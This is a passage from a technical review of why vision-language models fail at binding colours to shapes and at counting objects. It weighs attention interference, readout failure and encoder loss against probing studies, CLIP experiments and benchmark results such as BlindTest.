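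Looking inside a model is a better test than studying its errors. Haputhanthri and colleagues compared the vectors for 16 coloured letters in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The similarities between them correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected of a compositional code and at 0.63 with the pattern expected of a conjunctive one. If the compositional pattern gives two letters a similarity of 1 when they are identical, 0.5 when they share one feature and 0 otherwise, then a perfectly compositional code would also score 0.63 against the conjunctive pattern, so that score isn't a sign of a partly conjunctive code. For this model, at least, Campbell and colleagues' conclusion looks right, even though the errors alone don't establish it.

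### But a transformer keeps its patches apart

In the summed code, one set of units represents the whole scene. A transformer instead gives each image patch its own vector, so the red square and the blue circle are in different tokens and the network doesn't have to add them together.

Greff and colleagues' own survey supports this objection. Their argument about the superposition catastrophe concerns plain fully connected networks. The simplest remedy they list is to give each object a separate slot, and they mention networks with one slot per location in the image, which is much like a grid of patch tokens. Such a grid is only a partial remedy, because a large object covers many patches and the network still has to work out which patches go together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that the network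 can only do this through attention between tokens.

Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether two patches of a photograph belonged to the same object, and found that image encoders do learn this. On DINOv2-Large, an encoder trained without labels, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, where always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%. On CLIP it reached 82.9%. Huang and colleagues likewise found nearly all the binding information in the patch tokens. They also note that shared features lead to binding errors only under particular encoding schemes. The summed code is one such scheme, but it describes a single summary vector much better than it describes a grid of patches.

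### The reply: attention does the summing

Haputhanthri and colleagues accept that the patches are separate and attribute the interference to attention. If a query matches tokens by their features, tokens that share a feature with the target also get weight, and the weighted sum mixes the objects.

Suppose that a query looks for a green L, that each object has one token, and that each matching feature adds *s* to a token's score. The green L scores 2*s*, a red L or a green T scores *s*, and a red T scores 0. The formula for attention weights then gives the share that goes to the target among *N* distractors:

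distractors that share one feature: 1 / (1 + *N*e⁻ˢ)

distractors that share none: 1 / (1 + *N*e⁻²ˢ)

| Sharpness and number of distractors | Share one feature | Share no feature |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 2, 4 distractors | 65% | 93% |
| *s* = 2, 50 distractors | 13% | 52% |
| *s* = 4, 4 distractors | 93% | 99.9% |
| *s* = 4, 50 distractors | 52% | 98% |

If the target is removed, leaving equal numbers of red Ls and green Ts, attention splits evenly between them and returns a vector that is half red, half green, half L and half T. This vector contains both features of a green L, although the display has no green L. The model can therefore miss a target that is present or report one that is absent. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that distractors similar to the target caused both errors in three VLMs.

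Attention still does much better than the summed code. In a display with only a green L and a red T, and with *s* = 2, the green L gets 98% of the weight, so the model can easily distinguish this display from one with a red L and a green T. Interference becomes a matter of degree, which fits the behavior of models that handle a few objects well but get worse as more are added.

In the table, most of the interference is gone at *s* = 4, so a model that learned sharper matching could avoid most of the errors without giving up its compositional code. It could also select objects by position, as Qwen2-VL-7B does when it describes coloured shapes. The reply therefore depends on the empirical claim that attention in real models matches by feature and isn't sharp enough to prevent the errors. In a search task, Haputhanthri and colleagues did find that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended mostly to the distractors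 that shared a feature with the target.

*Human-Like Attention?* (2026) cites analyses in which self-attention in vision transformers behaves more like grouping similar tokens than searching for a particular target. These analyses are of limited help here because an image encoder usually doesn't receive the question, so it has no particular target to search for. Attention in the language model, which does receive the question, may work differently.

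The reply also changes the interference account. Originally, the account held that the model never had a usable record of which features went together. In the revised version, the patch tokens contain that record, but the model corrupts it before producing the answer. This brings the account close to the readout account, though the two still differ over the role of shared features.

### What the account predicts

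In this revised form, the account makes a fairly definite prediction on each of the four disputed questions.

- **Shared features or number of objects?** With the number of objects held fixed, errors should rise with what Campbell and colleagues call feature triplets: three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and they invite the model to report a yellow X. Counting should follow a different pattern. Five objects in five colours switch on five colour units, but five red squares switch on only one. So identical objects should be the hardest to count, yet they should cause no swaps in a description, because swapping their features changes nothing.
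- **Does the model hold the pairing?** The patch tokens should contain it, in a compositional form, and attention should stray to objects that share a feature with the target.
- **Do people and models fail alike?** A model that answers in one pass should resemble a person in a hurry, since Frankland and colleagues attribute both limits to shared codes. Its accuracy should fall with set size in conjunction search but not in feature search, and its counts should become unreliable beyond about four to six objects.
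- **Does handling objects one at a time help?** It should remove most of the errors. Campbell and colleagues tested a simple version by splitting a drawing into separate images. Haputhanthri and colleagues made a more specific prediction about training. A model trained to answer at once should learn shortcuts that fail on new kinds of display, while a model trained to point to each object in turn should keep its reusable features and carry the skill over.

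## The readout account: the count is encoded but the answer does not use it

According to the revised interference account, the patch tokens are correct and the errors arise later, in attention. The readout account holds that they arise later still, when the model turns the information into a word. Researchers have developed the readout account most fully for counting, where the answer is a single number that a probe can detect.

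The last step is simple. After its final layer, the language model has a vector *h* at the position just before the answer. The output layer stores a vector *u* for every word in its vocabulary and scores each word by a dot product:

score(word) = *u*(word) · *h*

The models in these studies pick the word with the highest score. A linear probe for counts from one to nine likewise picks the count with the highest score, using nine vectors of its own. So if a linear probe gets the right number from *h* and the model answers wrongly, *h* contained the number in a form that the output layer could have used.

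### Detecting 120 stones but naming at most 49

The small VLM that Pang and colleagues trained on Go boards could count higher in text than in images. They first taught its language model to count up to 99 characters in a text. Then they trained the whole model to count black stones on boards with at most 49. They also scattered white stones on the boards so the model couldn't judge the number from how full the board looked. The finished model counted perfectly up to 99 characters and up to 49 stones, but it was always wrong with 50 or more stones.

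Pang and colleagues trained the probe described earlier, which detects black stones in the encoder's patch tokens, only on boards with up to 49 stones, but the number it found matched the true number almost exactly on boards with up to 120. The model's wrong answers clustered on 49, 5, 6 or nothing at all. If the model had merely been unsure of the number, its answers should have scattered around the true one.

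This shows that the encoder preserves information about each stone, but not that the model holds a total, because the probe finds one stone at a time and the researchers do the adding. A token with a stone in it probably looks much the same on a board of 100 stones as on a board of 40, so it isn't surprising that the probe works far beyond its training range. The masking experiment described earlier has a similar limit. It used only boards within the training range, and when Pang and colleagues masked five stones, the answer dropped by exactly five in only about three-quarters of cases.

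A comparison task gives better evidence that the model encodes a total. The model was given a board and a list of characters and had to say whether the number of stones matched the number of characters. It was right more than 70% of the time for boards of 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%, although it could not name any of those numbers. Some of these comparisons need only a rough estimate of quantity, but the model must have encoded at least that.

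Pang and colleagues also identified the attention heads that the model needed to count stones and those it needed to count characters. In 74% of cases, the two sets did not overlap. They conclude that the model learned separate number systems for images and text, and that it can't connect them for quantities it never saw paired with a number word.

That explains why a model fails at 75 stones after training on 49. VLMs in ordinary use fail at much smaller numbers, which they have surely seen correctly labeled many times. Pang and colleagues tested one such model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on boards of 6 by 6 points with up to 20 black stones. Its counts became unreliable above about five stones and were almost never right by 15, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes found the stones with over 99% accuracy in the first 40 layers of the language model and became slightly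 less accurate in the last 20. So the signal is lost late, somewhere between the tokens that each mark a stone and the word that gives their number.

### A total in the final vector

A probe has to read the total from a single vector to show that the total itself reaches the end of the network. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, did this with images of one to nine identical shapes on a black background. In LLaVA-OneVision, a linear probe on the last token's vector after the final layer identified the count almost perfectly. The model's own answers, computed from the same vector, were about 30 percentage points less accurate. The other four models with an image encoder and a language model showed the same pattern.

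The probe's score is hard to interpret because the images repeat the same arrangements of positions. There were 729 arrangements, and each appeared 24 times, once for every kind of object. Alghisi and colleagues tested the probe on images held out from its training, but unless they held out whole arrangements, the training images could have included each test arrangement in another colour or shape.

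They then retrained only the output layer. The training images showed white shapes and coloured plus signs, none of which appeared in the test. They also retrained the output layer separately on 3,000 photographs.

| Model | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% | 66.6% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
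| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 81.1% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

This is the best evidence that some counting errors come from the output layer, since nothing else in the model changed and the gain carried over to new objects. But the output layer accounts for only some of the errors. LLaVA-OneVision gained 13.6 points on shapes, less than half of the 30-point gap between its accuracy and the probe's. On photographs the average gain was 4.5 points. Alghisi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the complexity of photographs and to objects that are rare in the training set. If they are right, many of the errors on photographs must arise before the output layer.

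*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) compared the same two readouts on videos, in which the task was to count repetitions of an action. Its artificial clips, for example of a flashing disc, lasted four seconds and contained 1 to 20 repetitions. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were within one of the true count on 17.5% of these clips, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B's on 16.1%. Probes on the final vector were within one on 92.5% and 91.4%, respectively.

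Those figures probably overstate the case. The models received about 16 frames of each clip, too few to distinguish most of the flashes in the longest sequences, which had 20. A probe could still identify the clip from which frames happened to show the disc, even if nothing in the model had counted the flashes. The results on real exercise videos are less dramatic but easier to trust. For clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were within one of the correct count on 4.7% of clips, and the probe's were on 39.4%. A probe trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing, and clip length explained only part of the real probe's success. At 7 to 13 repetitions, however, the probe on Cosmos-Reason2-8B was no more accurate than the model's answers.

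The gap between probe and answer also appears without images. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested seven language models on counting words in a list. When the models answered wrongly, probes on the last layer still decoded the true count 85% to 96% of the time. This suggests that part of the problem in VLMs comes from their language models. The study does not claim that the output layer uses the same directions in the vector as the probe does. Its probes, which decode the total directly, failed on counts beyond their training range. This is another reason to think that the Go-board probe worked at 120 stones because it only had to recognise stones.

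### Two directions for one number

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, examined whether VLMs fail to use the correct count because they encode it in different directions from their answer. They showed four VLMs images of one to nine shapes and trained two probes on the vector of the last text token, one to predict the true count and one to predict the model's answer. The true-count probe was most accurate in earlier layers, while the answer probe reached its best accuracy only near the end. They then measured the overlap between the directions the two probes read from, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was close to 0 for the more flexible types of probe and higher, but still only partial, for linear probes.

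To test whether the direction for the true count affects the answer, InternVL2-1B's vector was pushed away from the number the model was about to give and towards the correct one. On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. On two of the other three image sets, it rose by 6 to 8 points. A random push of the same size didn't help, and a strong one lowered accuracy.

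The researchers needed the correct answer to choose the direction of the push, so the push itself supplied the correct count. The experiment therefore shows that this direction influences the output, but not that the model already held the correct count there. It may be more telling that accuracy stayed below 50% even with the answer supplied.

Their correction method doesn't need the correct answer, because a third probe estimates whether the model's answer is wrong. If the probe flags an error, the model gets the question again, along with its first answer and a message that this answer is definitely wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on images with varied colours and shapes, where accuracy went from 34.6% to 50.2%. Accuracy on those images was 50.9% when the model was asked again about every image, and 45.7% when it was asked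 again about as many randomly picked images as the probe had flagged, so most of the gain came from asking again.

The probe mattered more for InternVL2-1B. On the same images, asking the model again about every image lowered its accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, while asking again only about flagged images raised it to 31.8%. But the second attempt fixed only 8% to 17% of its flagged errors, depending on the images and the probe. Random guessing among the eight remaining numbers would fix 12.5%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the second attempt fixed 25% to 61% of flagged errors, which is much harder to explain by guessing.

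El-Shangiti and colleagues warn that the accuracy of their error probes doesn't show that a model registers its own mistakes. The probes also worked well on vectors from the image encoder, which has no access to the model's answer. The likely reason is that models make more errors on crowded images, so a probe can predict errors from how crowded the image is. Probes on the language model's vectors can use the same shortcut, because those vectors also reflect the number of objects.

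### Redirecting attention, and comparing a model with its own encoder

Retraining and steering act on the end of the network. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) changed attention in the language model instead. Their hypothesis, which belongs to the interference account, is that attention spreads too widely to represent each object separately, so the objects blend and the model undercounts.

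Crude changes to the attention weights mostly lowered accuracy. Doubling the weights on all image tokens in every layer cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on artificial images from 33% to 7%. The most consistent method used a separate program to outline the objects, then doubled the attention on tokens that covered an object and halved it on the background in the last layers. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 33% to 35% on artificial images and from 22% to 26% on photographs, but Kimi-VL-A3B got slightly worse on both.

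These small gains are only weak evidence against interference, because the method directs attention to all the objects at once and does nothing to keep them apart. Their small size does make it unlikely that the models were looking in the wrong place. Sengupta and colleagues found that attention fell on the objects in much the same way in images with fewer than 10 objects as in images with more than 30, although the errors were much larger for the crowded images.

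Comparing a whole VLM with its own image encoder also shows what information the language model fails to use. For counting, Alghisi and colleagues used probes to show that the encoder's average token contains enough information to solve the task. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with direct readouts of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The VLMs did far worse, often close to chance.

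*Hidden in plain sight* tests three explanations for the failures. The visual information might degrade as it passes through the model, but it remained accessible throughout. The questions might be badly worded, but learned additions to the prompt helped only a little. The third explanation, that the language model doesn't use the information, had the most support. Retraining the language model alone improved results more than retraining only the encoder or the connecting module. It also reduced the model's bias towards particular answers in multiple-choice questions.

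These tasks don't involve counting, and retraining a whole language model changes far more than its output layer. The result therefore supports a broad version of the readout account, in which the language model fails to use what it receives. It leaves open whether the failure happens in the last step or in the attention layers before it, where the interference account now places it. The same is true of *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), which attributes 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's on questions about colour, material and shape to evidence that the model encoded but didn't use.

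### The interference reply

Defenders of the interference account can accept nearly all of these probe results, because a linear probe can decode the number of objects even from a code that has lost which colour goes with which shape. In the summed code from the previous section, a red square and a blue circle can't be told apart from a blue square and a red circle, but adding the two colour units gives the correct count of 2 in both cases.

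A vector can even encode a total without representing any objects. El-Shangiti and colleagues drew their shapes at a fixed size, so in images with only one type of shape, the coloured area grew in proportion to the number of shapes. A probe based only on that area would get the count right.

The second part of the reply is about how a model could compute a total from its tokens. Attention returns a weighted average, and the average of 20 identical stones is the same as the average of five. The number survives only in how the weight divides between the stones and the rest of the board. If a query scores *s* on a token with a black stone and 0 on every other token, the share of attention that goes to *N* stones on a board of 361 points is

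*N*eˢ / (*N*eˢ + 361 − *N*)

The table shows how much one more stone changes this share:

| Sharpness | From 5 to 6 stones | From 50 to 51 stones |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| *s* = 2 | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| *s* = 4 | 4.6 points | 0.2 points |

Sharper matching makes small numbers easy to tell apart and large ones hard. If the later layers can't resolve the small differences between large counts, a single step of this kind would give reliable counts of a few objects but rough estimates of many, even if every patch token were correct. Real networks can do better by combining many attention heads, and the Go-board model counted perfectly up to 49, but the calculation shows that correct patch tokens don't guarantee a usable total.

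The reply works well against probes that examine one stone at a time, but less well against Alghisi and colleagues' probes on the final vector. If a linear probe can read the exact number from the vector that the output layer uses, any earlier confusion did not destroy the number. The gain from retraining the output layer confirms that some of the gap arose in that layer. For plain images of up to nine shapes, the readout account explains a substantial part of the counting errors.

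### Predictions that separate the two accounts

The clearest test, described earlier, is to fix the number of objects and vary how similar they are. If interference causes the errors, similar objects should be harder to count. The readout account can explain that result only if similarity also changes how the output layer responds. Campbell and colleagues ran a version of this test on the 2024 models, and two of the probe studies contain relevant results.

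El-Shangiti and colleagues tested four models on four sets of images that differ in whether the shapes and colours vary. Varying only the colours raised all four models' accuracy by 0.2 to 6.1 points, as interference predicts. Contrary to that prediction, varying only the shapes lowered the accuracy of the strongest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 90.6% on identical objects to 67.0%. Probes recovered the true count from this model almost perfectly on all four sets, so the model still encoded the count when its answers got worse, which favours the readout account.

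Alghisi and colleagues' results with distractors suggest that some counting errors arise before the readout. They asked models to count the large magenta circles in images that also contained other shapes. Averaged over seven models, accuracy dropped by 14.0 points with small red stars, which share nothing with the target, 15.9 with large red stars, 19.3 with large magenta stars and 23.1 with large red circles. Accuracy tended to drop more when the distractors shared more features with the target, although InternVL3 did better with most distractors than without them. The researchers ran their probes only on images without distractors, so it isn't known whether the right number is still in the final vector when red circles are present. If it is, the readout account can explain these errors too, but if the probe fails along with the model, the confusion between objects must have happened earlier.

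The wrong answers can also help distinguish a faulty output layer from interference. A faulty output layer should favour certain numbers whatever the image shows, as the Go-board model did with 49. Khoshnoodi and Bargal found the same in videos. When they compared only the scores of the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL-8B settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2-8B on "eighteen". Interference should produce errors that depend on which objects are in the image. Qwen3-VL-32B's errors on Go boards fit neither pattern neatly, since its answers spread widely above and below the true number.

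The accounts differ most outside counting. An output layer that favours "fifteen" doesn't explain why a model assigns one shape's colour to another, and a probe for the number of objects can't show whether the model's vectors hold the correct pairs of colour and shape.

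## The encoder account: what is lost before the language model begins

According to the encoder account, the pairing of colour and shape is already lost or unusable when the image tokens leave the encoder. Researchers have proposed that this may happen because the encoder's training never rewards binding, or because the encoder processes images too coarsely to keep small or neighbouring objects apart.

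### Learning to match images with captions

CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, learned from a vast number of images and captions on the internet. In contrastive training, the model receives a batch of image-caption pairs and scores every image against every caption. The score *s* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by a learned constant. For image *i*, the scores turn into probabilities:

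P(caption *j* | image *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

Training raises the probability of the matching caption given an image, and of the matching image given a caption.

Suppose a batch contains the captions "a red square and a blue circle", "a green star and a yellow cross" and "a dog on a beach". A model that only detects which features are present can match all three to their images. It has difficulty only if the batch also contains "a blue square and a red circle", which has the same features as the first caption and so gets the same score. The correct caption's probability then can't exceed 50%.

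A training batch very rarely contains both a caption and its swapped version, which names the same two objects with their attributes exchanged. If every caption named two of 1,000 kinds of object, each with a different one of 100 attributes, there would be about 4.9 billion possible captions. In random batches of 4,096, a given caption would appear with its swapped version about once in 1.2 million batches. Real captions aren't random, but the calculation shows how little a model gains in contrastive training from binding attributes to objects.

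### CLIP as a bag of words

In 2022, Lewis and colleagues found that CLIP struggles with combinations of features in simple scenes with two objects. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave CLIP images with their captions and with copies of those captions that had words swapped. CLIP often couldn't tell the two captions apart. They concluded that CLIP behaves like a bag of words, treating a caption as an unordered set of words, and that this is enough to do well at matching images with captions.

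Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, reproduced the failure and looked for its source. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped, a test where guessing gives 50%, it scored 56% on rendered shapes and 50% to 51% on two sets of rendered animals.

They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone to identify the colour of a particular object, such as the cube. On held-out images of shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time, and on caption vectors 100%. The baseline should be higher than the 12% expected from guessing among the eight colours, because a vector that records both colours but not their pairing still narrows the choice to two. Koishigarina and colleagues deliberately trained an image encoder to be a bag of words, and probes on its vectors reached 66%.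 CLIP's 96% is well above that, so its summary vector does contain the pairing for two objects. With more objects, the image probes' accuracy fell gradually from about 90% to about 60%.

If both vectors contain the pairing, the problem may lie in the comparison between them. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the caption vector by one learned matrix before the comparison and left both encoders unchanged. They trained the matrix with hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single detail, in this case swapped attributes. Accuracy on the rendered shapes rose from 58% to 95%. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in CLIP. The gains were smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on SugarCrepe, a widely used test of swapped captions, rose from 62% to 74%.

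Their conjunction search experiment is less convincing. They trained a classifier on CLIP's image vectors to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects. They take this as evidence of binding. But a classifier could also detect the extra object from a code that sums features precisely, for the same reason it could detect a green L among red Ls and green Ts.

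### Scene vectors that add up from object vectors

Uselis and colleagues examined how CLIP's vector stores the pairing. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging CLIP's vectors for all scenes containing it. The sum of two object vectors was close to the vector of the scene with both objects. For images of rendered animals, these sums accounted for 75% of the variation among scene vectors, or 84% with separate averages for each position. For captions, the figures were 90% and 92%. An untrained network reached 47% and 53% on the images, so some of this structure comes from the network's design and the images rather than from training.

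The sums can also be edited. Subtracting the red cube's vector from the vector of a scene with a red cube and a green sphere, then adding the blue cube's, gives a result that behaves like the vector of a scene with a blue cube and a green sphere. On rendered shapes, edited vectors retrieved the right scene essentially every time, and 97% of the time when the object vectors came from images of single objects.

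A sum of object vectors preserves the pairing only if each object's vector is more than its colour plus its shape. In CLIP, object vectors contain a little more than that. Sums of feature vectors alone accounted for 71% of the variation among the animal images, compared with 84% for sums of object vectors. Subtracting the feature vectors from an image's vector reduced probe accuracy from 94% to 5% for features, but only from 96% to 85% for objects. Subtracting the object vectors made both kinds of probe fail almost completely. This explains much of the bag-of-words behaviour. The cosine between an image and a caption mostly compares features, and the small part that records which colour goes with which shape affects the score only if both encoders compute it in the same way.

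CLIP probably doesn't combine features by a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues call the mapping from a scene's list of features to its vector the binding function. They measured its complexity by training small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector from the list, then testing them on scenes where every object was a new combination of familiar features, such as a red cube after training on other red things and other cubes. If CLIP used a simple rule, the networks should have learned it.

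For features, probes on the predicted vectors were right more than 80% of the time once training covered over 30% of the objects. For objects, accuracy on CLIP's image vectors never exceeded 20%, even with the widest networks and training on 90% of the objects. Decision-tree methods did no better. CLIP therefore seems to encode each combination in its own way, so the image and text encoders have no common rule that would make their vectors match for combinations they haven't learned. Complexity here is relative to the predicting networks, as the researchers acknowledge, so a rule that these networks can't learn may still exist.

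### Models that do learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues then trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects. They varied the share of possible objects that appeared in training and tested only on the rest. The models needed about half of the objects in training to bind accurately when there were 400 possible objects, but only about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. With 125,000, the largest number tested, increasing the share from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect. The main experiments used symbols instead of pictures, but encoders trained on pixels gave similar results.

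The successful models combined features by something close to multiplication. Give red the value 1, blue 2, square 3 and circle 4. Adding everything up gives 10 for either pairing, as in the summed code. Multiplying within each object first gives

(1 × 3) + (2 × 4) = 11 for the red square and blue circle,

(2 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 10 for the blue square and red circle.

The real models use vectors instead of single numbers. The formula that fitted them best multiplies the features of both objects together, with separate vectors for the first and the second object. Across about 500 trained models, those that fitted this formula better also bound new objects better. When applied to CLIP, the formula recovered the features but almost none of the objects.

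In the interference account, Campbell and colleagues expect that a model trained out of its binding errors would lose the ability to generalize. A model that represents objects as products of shared feature vectors avoids this trade-off, because it reuses "red" and "square" and still gives every combination a distinct code. This has been demonstrated only with two objects at a time, though, and interference is worst with many.

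CLIP also differs greatly from a VLM. A VLM built on CLIP discards the text encoder and the matching score, and a connecting module and language model learn to use the image tokens directly. The success of a single matrix suggests that this is easy for two simple shapes. CLIP's irregular code could still cause errors, because the language model might have to learn separately how the encoder represents each combination. If so, errors should be most frequent for unusual combinations, such as a purple banana.

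### Remedies in training

Hard negatives are the most popular remedy. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used them to train a version of CLIP called NegCLIP, making wrong captions by shuffling the nouns and adjectives of correct ones.

*Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (Assouel, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) changes the comparison between caption and image instead. In its object-centric CLIP, a language model first splits the caption into objects, such as "red square" and "blue circle", and the relations between them. Each object becomes a query. Each image patch divides its weight among the queries, whereas in ordinary attention each query divides its weight among the patches. A patch that goes mostly to the circle therefore contributes little to the square. Extra queries absorb the background. The model then compares each object's phrase with the vector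 from its query, instead of comparing one vector for the whole caption with one for the whole image. For the swapped caption, "blue square" has no good match.

They compared this model with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on pictures of textured animals. After training on 70% of the possible pairs of animals, object-centric CLIP chose the right caption 97% of the time without any hard negatives. OpenCLIP reached 70%, and adding hard negatives for 70% of the pairs raised it only to 81%. The results on SugarCrepe's photographs show where the method helps:

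| Model | Attributes swapped | One object replaced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 66.2% | 93.8% |
| OpenCLIP after further training | 72.4% | 95.4% |
| NegCLIP | 75.4% | 92.7% |
| Object-centric CLIP, OpenCLIP image encoder | 87.5% | 94.6% |
| Object-centric CLIP, DINOv2 image encoder | 88.9% | 95.9% |

A model that treats the caption as a bag of words can detect a replaced object, and the models hardly differ on that task. Only swapped attributes require binding. Removing the competition between queries lowered the score by only three points, so most of the improvement probably comes from comparing objects one by one. Splitting the caption also helps, because it settles which adjective goes with which noun before the model processes the image.

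*No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, 2026) also compares short phrases with image vectors that the model pools separately for each phrase, and reports leading results on standard tests. Pham argues that a step in the encoders destroys all the information needed to learn binding, but this is hard to reconcile with the probes that read the pairing from CLIP's finished vectors. The remedies fit better with the weaker claim that a single vector per image makes the pairing hard to use, which is less of a problem for VLMs. *Lost in the Slots*, a study from November 2026, adds that earlier work leaves open whether existing object-centric representations are enough to prevent binding failures in practice.

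### Hard negatives for whole VLMs

Hard-negative training also raises the scores of complete VLMs, but a higher score doesn't show what the model learned. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tested this with 2,860 multiple-choice questions about positions, colours, counts and the relation of parts to wholes. Each question had two hard negatives as wrong options. One control replaced every image with a plain grey one. With the grey images, six models still answered 66% to 95% of a larger set of part-whole questions correctly, so those questions hardly test vision.

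Chodavarapu trained three VLMs on the questions and then tested them on an independent benchmark, CV-Bench, whose spatial questions offer two options. Some models prefer whichever option comes first, so the study asked each question in both orders and averaged the results:

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All four types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
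| Positions only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| All types except positions | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Most of the improvement required training on positions. When LLaVA-NeXT was trained only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", it also improved on "above" and "below", by about two-thirds as much as with full spatial training. But the improvement carried over little to other tasks. On true-or-false statements about positions, only LLaVA-NeXT improved, by at most three points. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on colour questions, which are closest to the binding problem, fell from 73.3% to 72.4%.

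The hard negatives may not have mattered. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5, training on the right answers alone gave 51.3% on Chodavarapu's own questions, and adding the terms that compare right answers with wrong ones gave 51.5%. For Idefics2, the training changed only the language model, so the six-point gain on positions can't have come from a better encoder. At least some of the spatial information that Idefics2 had failed to use was already in the image tokens.

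### How much detail a token can hold

The other version of the encoder account is that the encoder loses detail. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a shape 160 pixels wide spans about 10 patches, while one 16 pixels wide spans only one or two. Showing the same scene at a higher resolution spreads each object over more patches, but it also increases the number of tokens, so models shrink large images or limit the number of tokens. The 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, used 85 tokens for an image at low resolution. At high resolution it added 170 tokens for every tile of 512 by 512 pixels, or one for each area of about 39 by 39 pixels.

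When two small objects fall within one token's area, a single vector has to represent both. Attention between tokens can't separate them, because they share one token. This is the same problem as with the summed code, but within a single token. In Gemma 4, a token covers 48 by 48 pixels after pooling, so a red square and a blue circle, each 20 pixels wide, could share a token. That token's vector would then have to encode which color goes with which shape.

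A token's vector can be long enough to hold every pixel value in its patch, so turning a patch into a token doesn't necessarily lose detail. Whether the encoder keeps that detail through its later layers depends on what its training rewards, and captions rarely describe something as small as a three-pixel gap.

### Overlapping circles and circled letters

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) argued in *Vision language models are blind* that these models see poorly, using a set of simple tasks called BlindTest. Models had to say whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, and which letter of a word had a red oval around it. They also had to count overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and coloured paths on a simplified subway map. Four leading models averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest,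 at 77.84%, and GPT-4o scored 50.23%.

Models that read a word perfectly often named a neighbour of the circled letter, and they did better with spaces between the letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100% when the circles no longer overlapped. This looks like coarse vision. The researchers suggest that because the encoder processes the image without the question, it can't capture more detail in the gap the question is about. Longer reasoning didn't help. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75% normally and 71.59% in its thinking version, as one would expect if the missing detail never reached the language model.

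Other results count against that explanation. Enlarging the images made little difference on most tasks, even though the narrowest gap between two circles grew from under 3 pixels in the smallest images to about 8 in the largest. The test is not decisive, however, because a model that shrinks all images to one size would lose the extra pixels.

Some errors had nothing to do with visual perception. When Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong count for more than five overlapping circles, its answer was "5" 99.74% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five interlocking rings.

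The strongest evidence against the encoder account comes from probes by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues. They averaged the patch vectors of two small VLMs and trained linear classifiers on the result. The classifiers were at least 99.47% accurate at detecting whether two circles overlapped and counting how often two lines crossed. The VLMs themselves scored 73% and 84% on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing gives 33%. The language model also mattered by itself. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision have the same image encoder, but the one with a 72-billion-parameter language model was far better at reading circled letters than the one with 0.5 billion. The researchers conclude that the language model fails to turn the information into the right words, which is the readout account. Their probes cover only the two simplest tasks, so the encoder may still lose information needed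 for crowded ones, such as the subway maps.

Newer models have largely solved BlindTest. In Qwen's comparison from early 2026, three Qwen3.5 models scored 96.7% to 97.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.5%, the largest Qwen3-VL 79.5% and GPT-5 mini 75.8%. The images are easy to generate, so developers could train on similar ones, and a high score needn't mean better vision in general. Strong models still did poorly on BabyVision, another test of basic visual skills. The same Qwen3.5 models' best scores were between 38% and 45%, and Alibaba Cloud, which develops Qwen, lists 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

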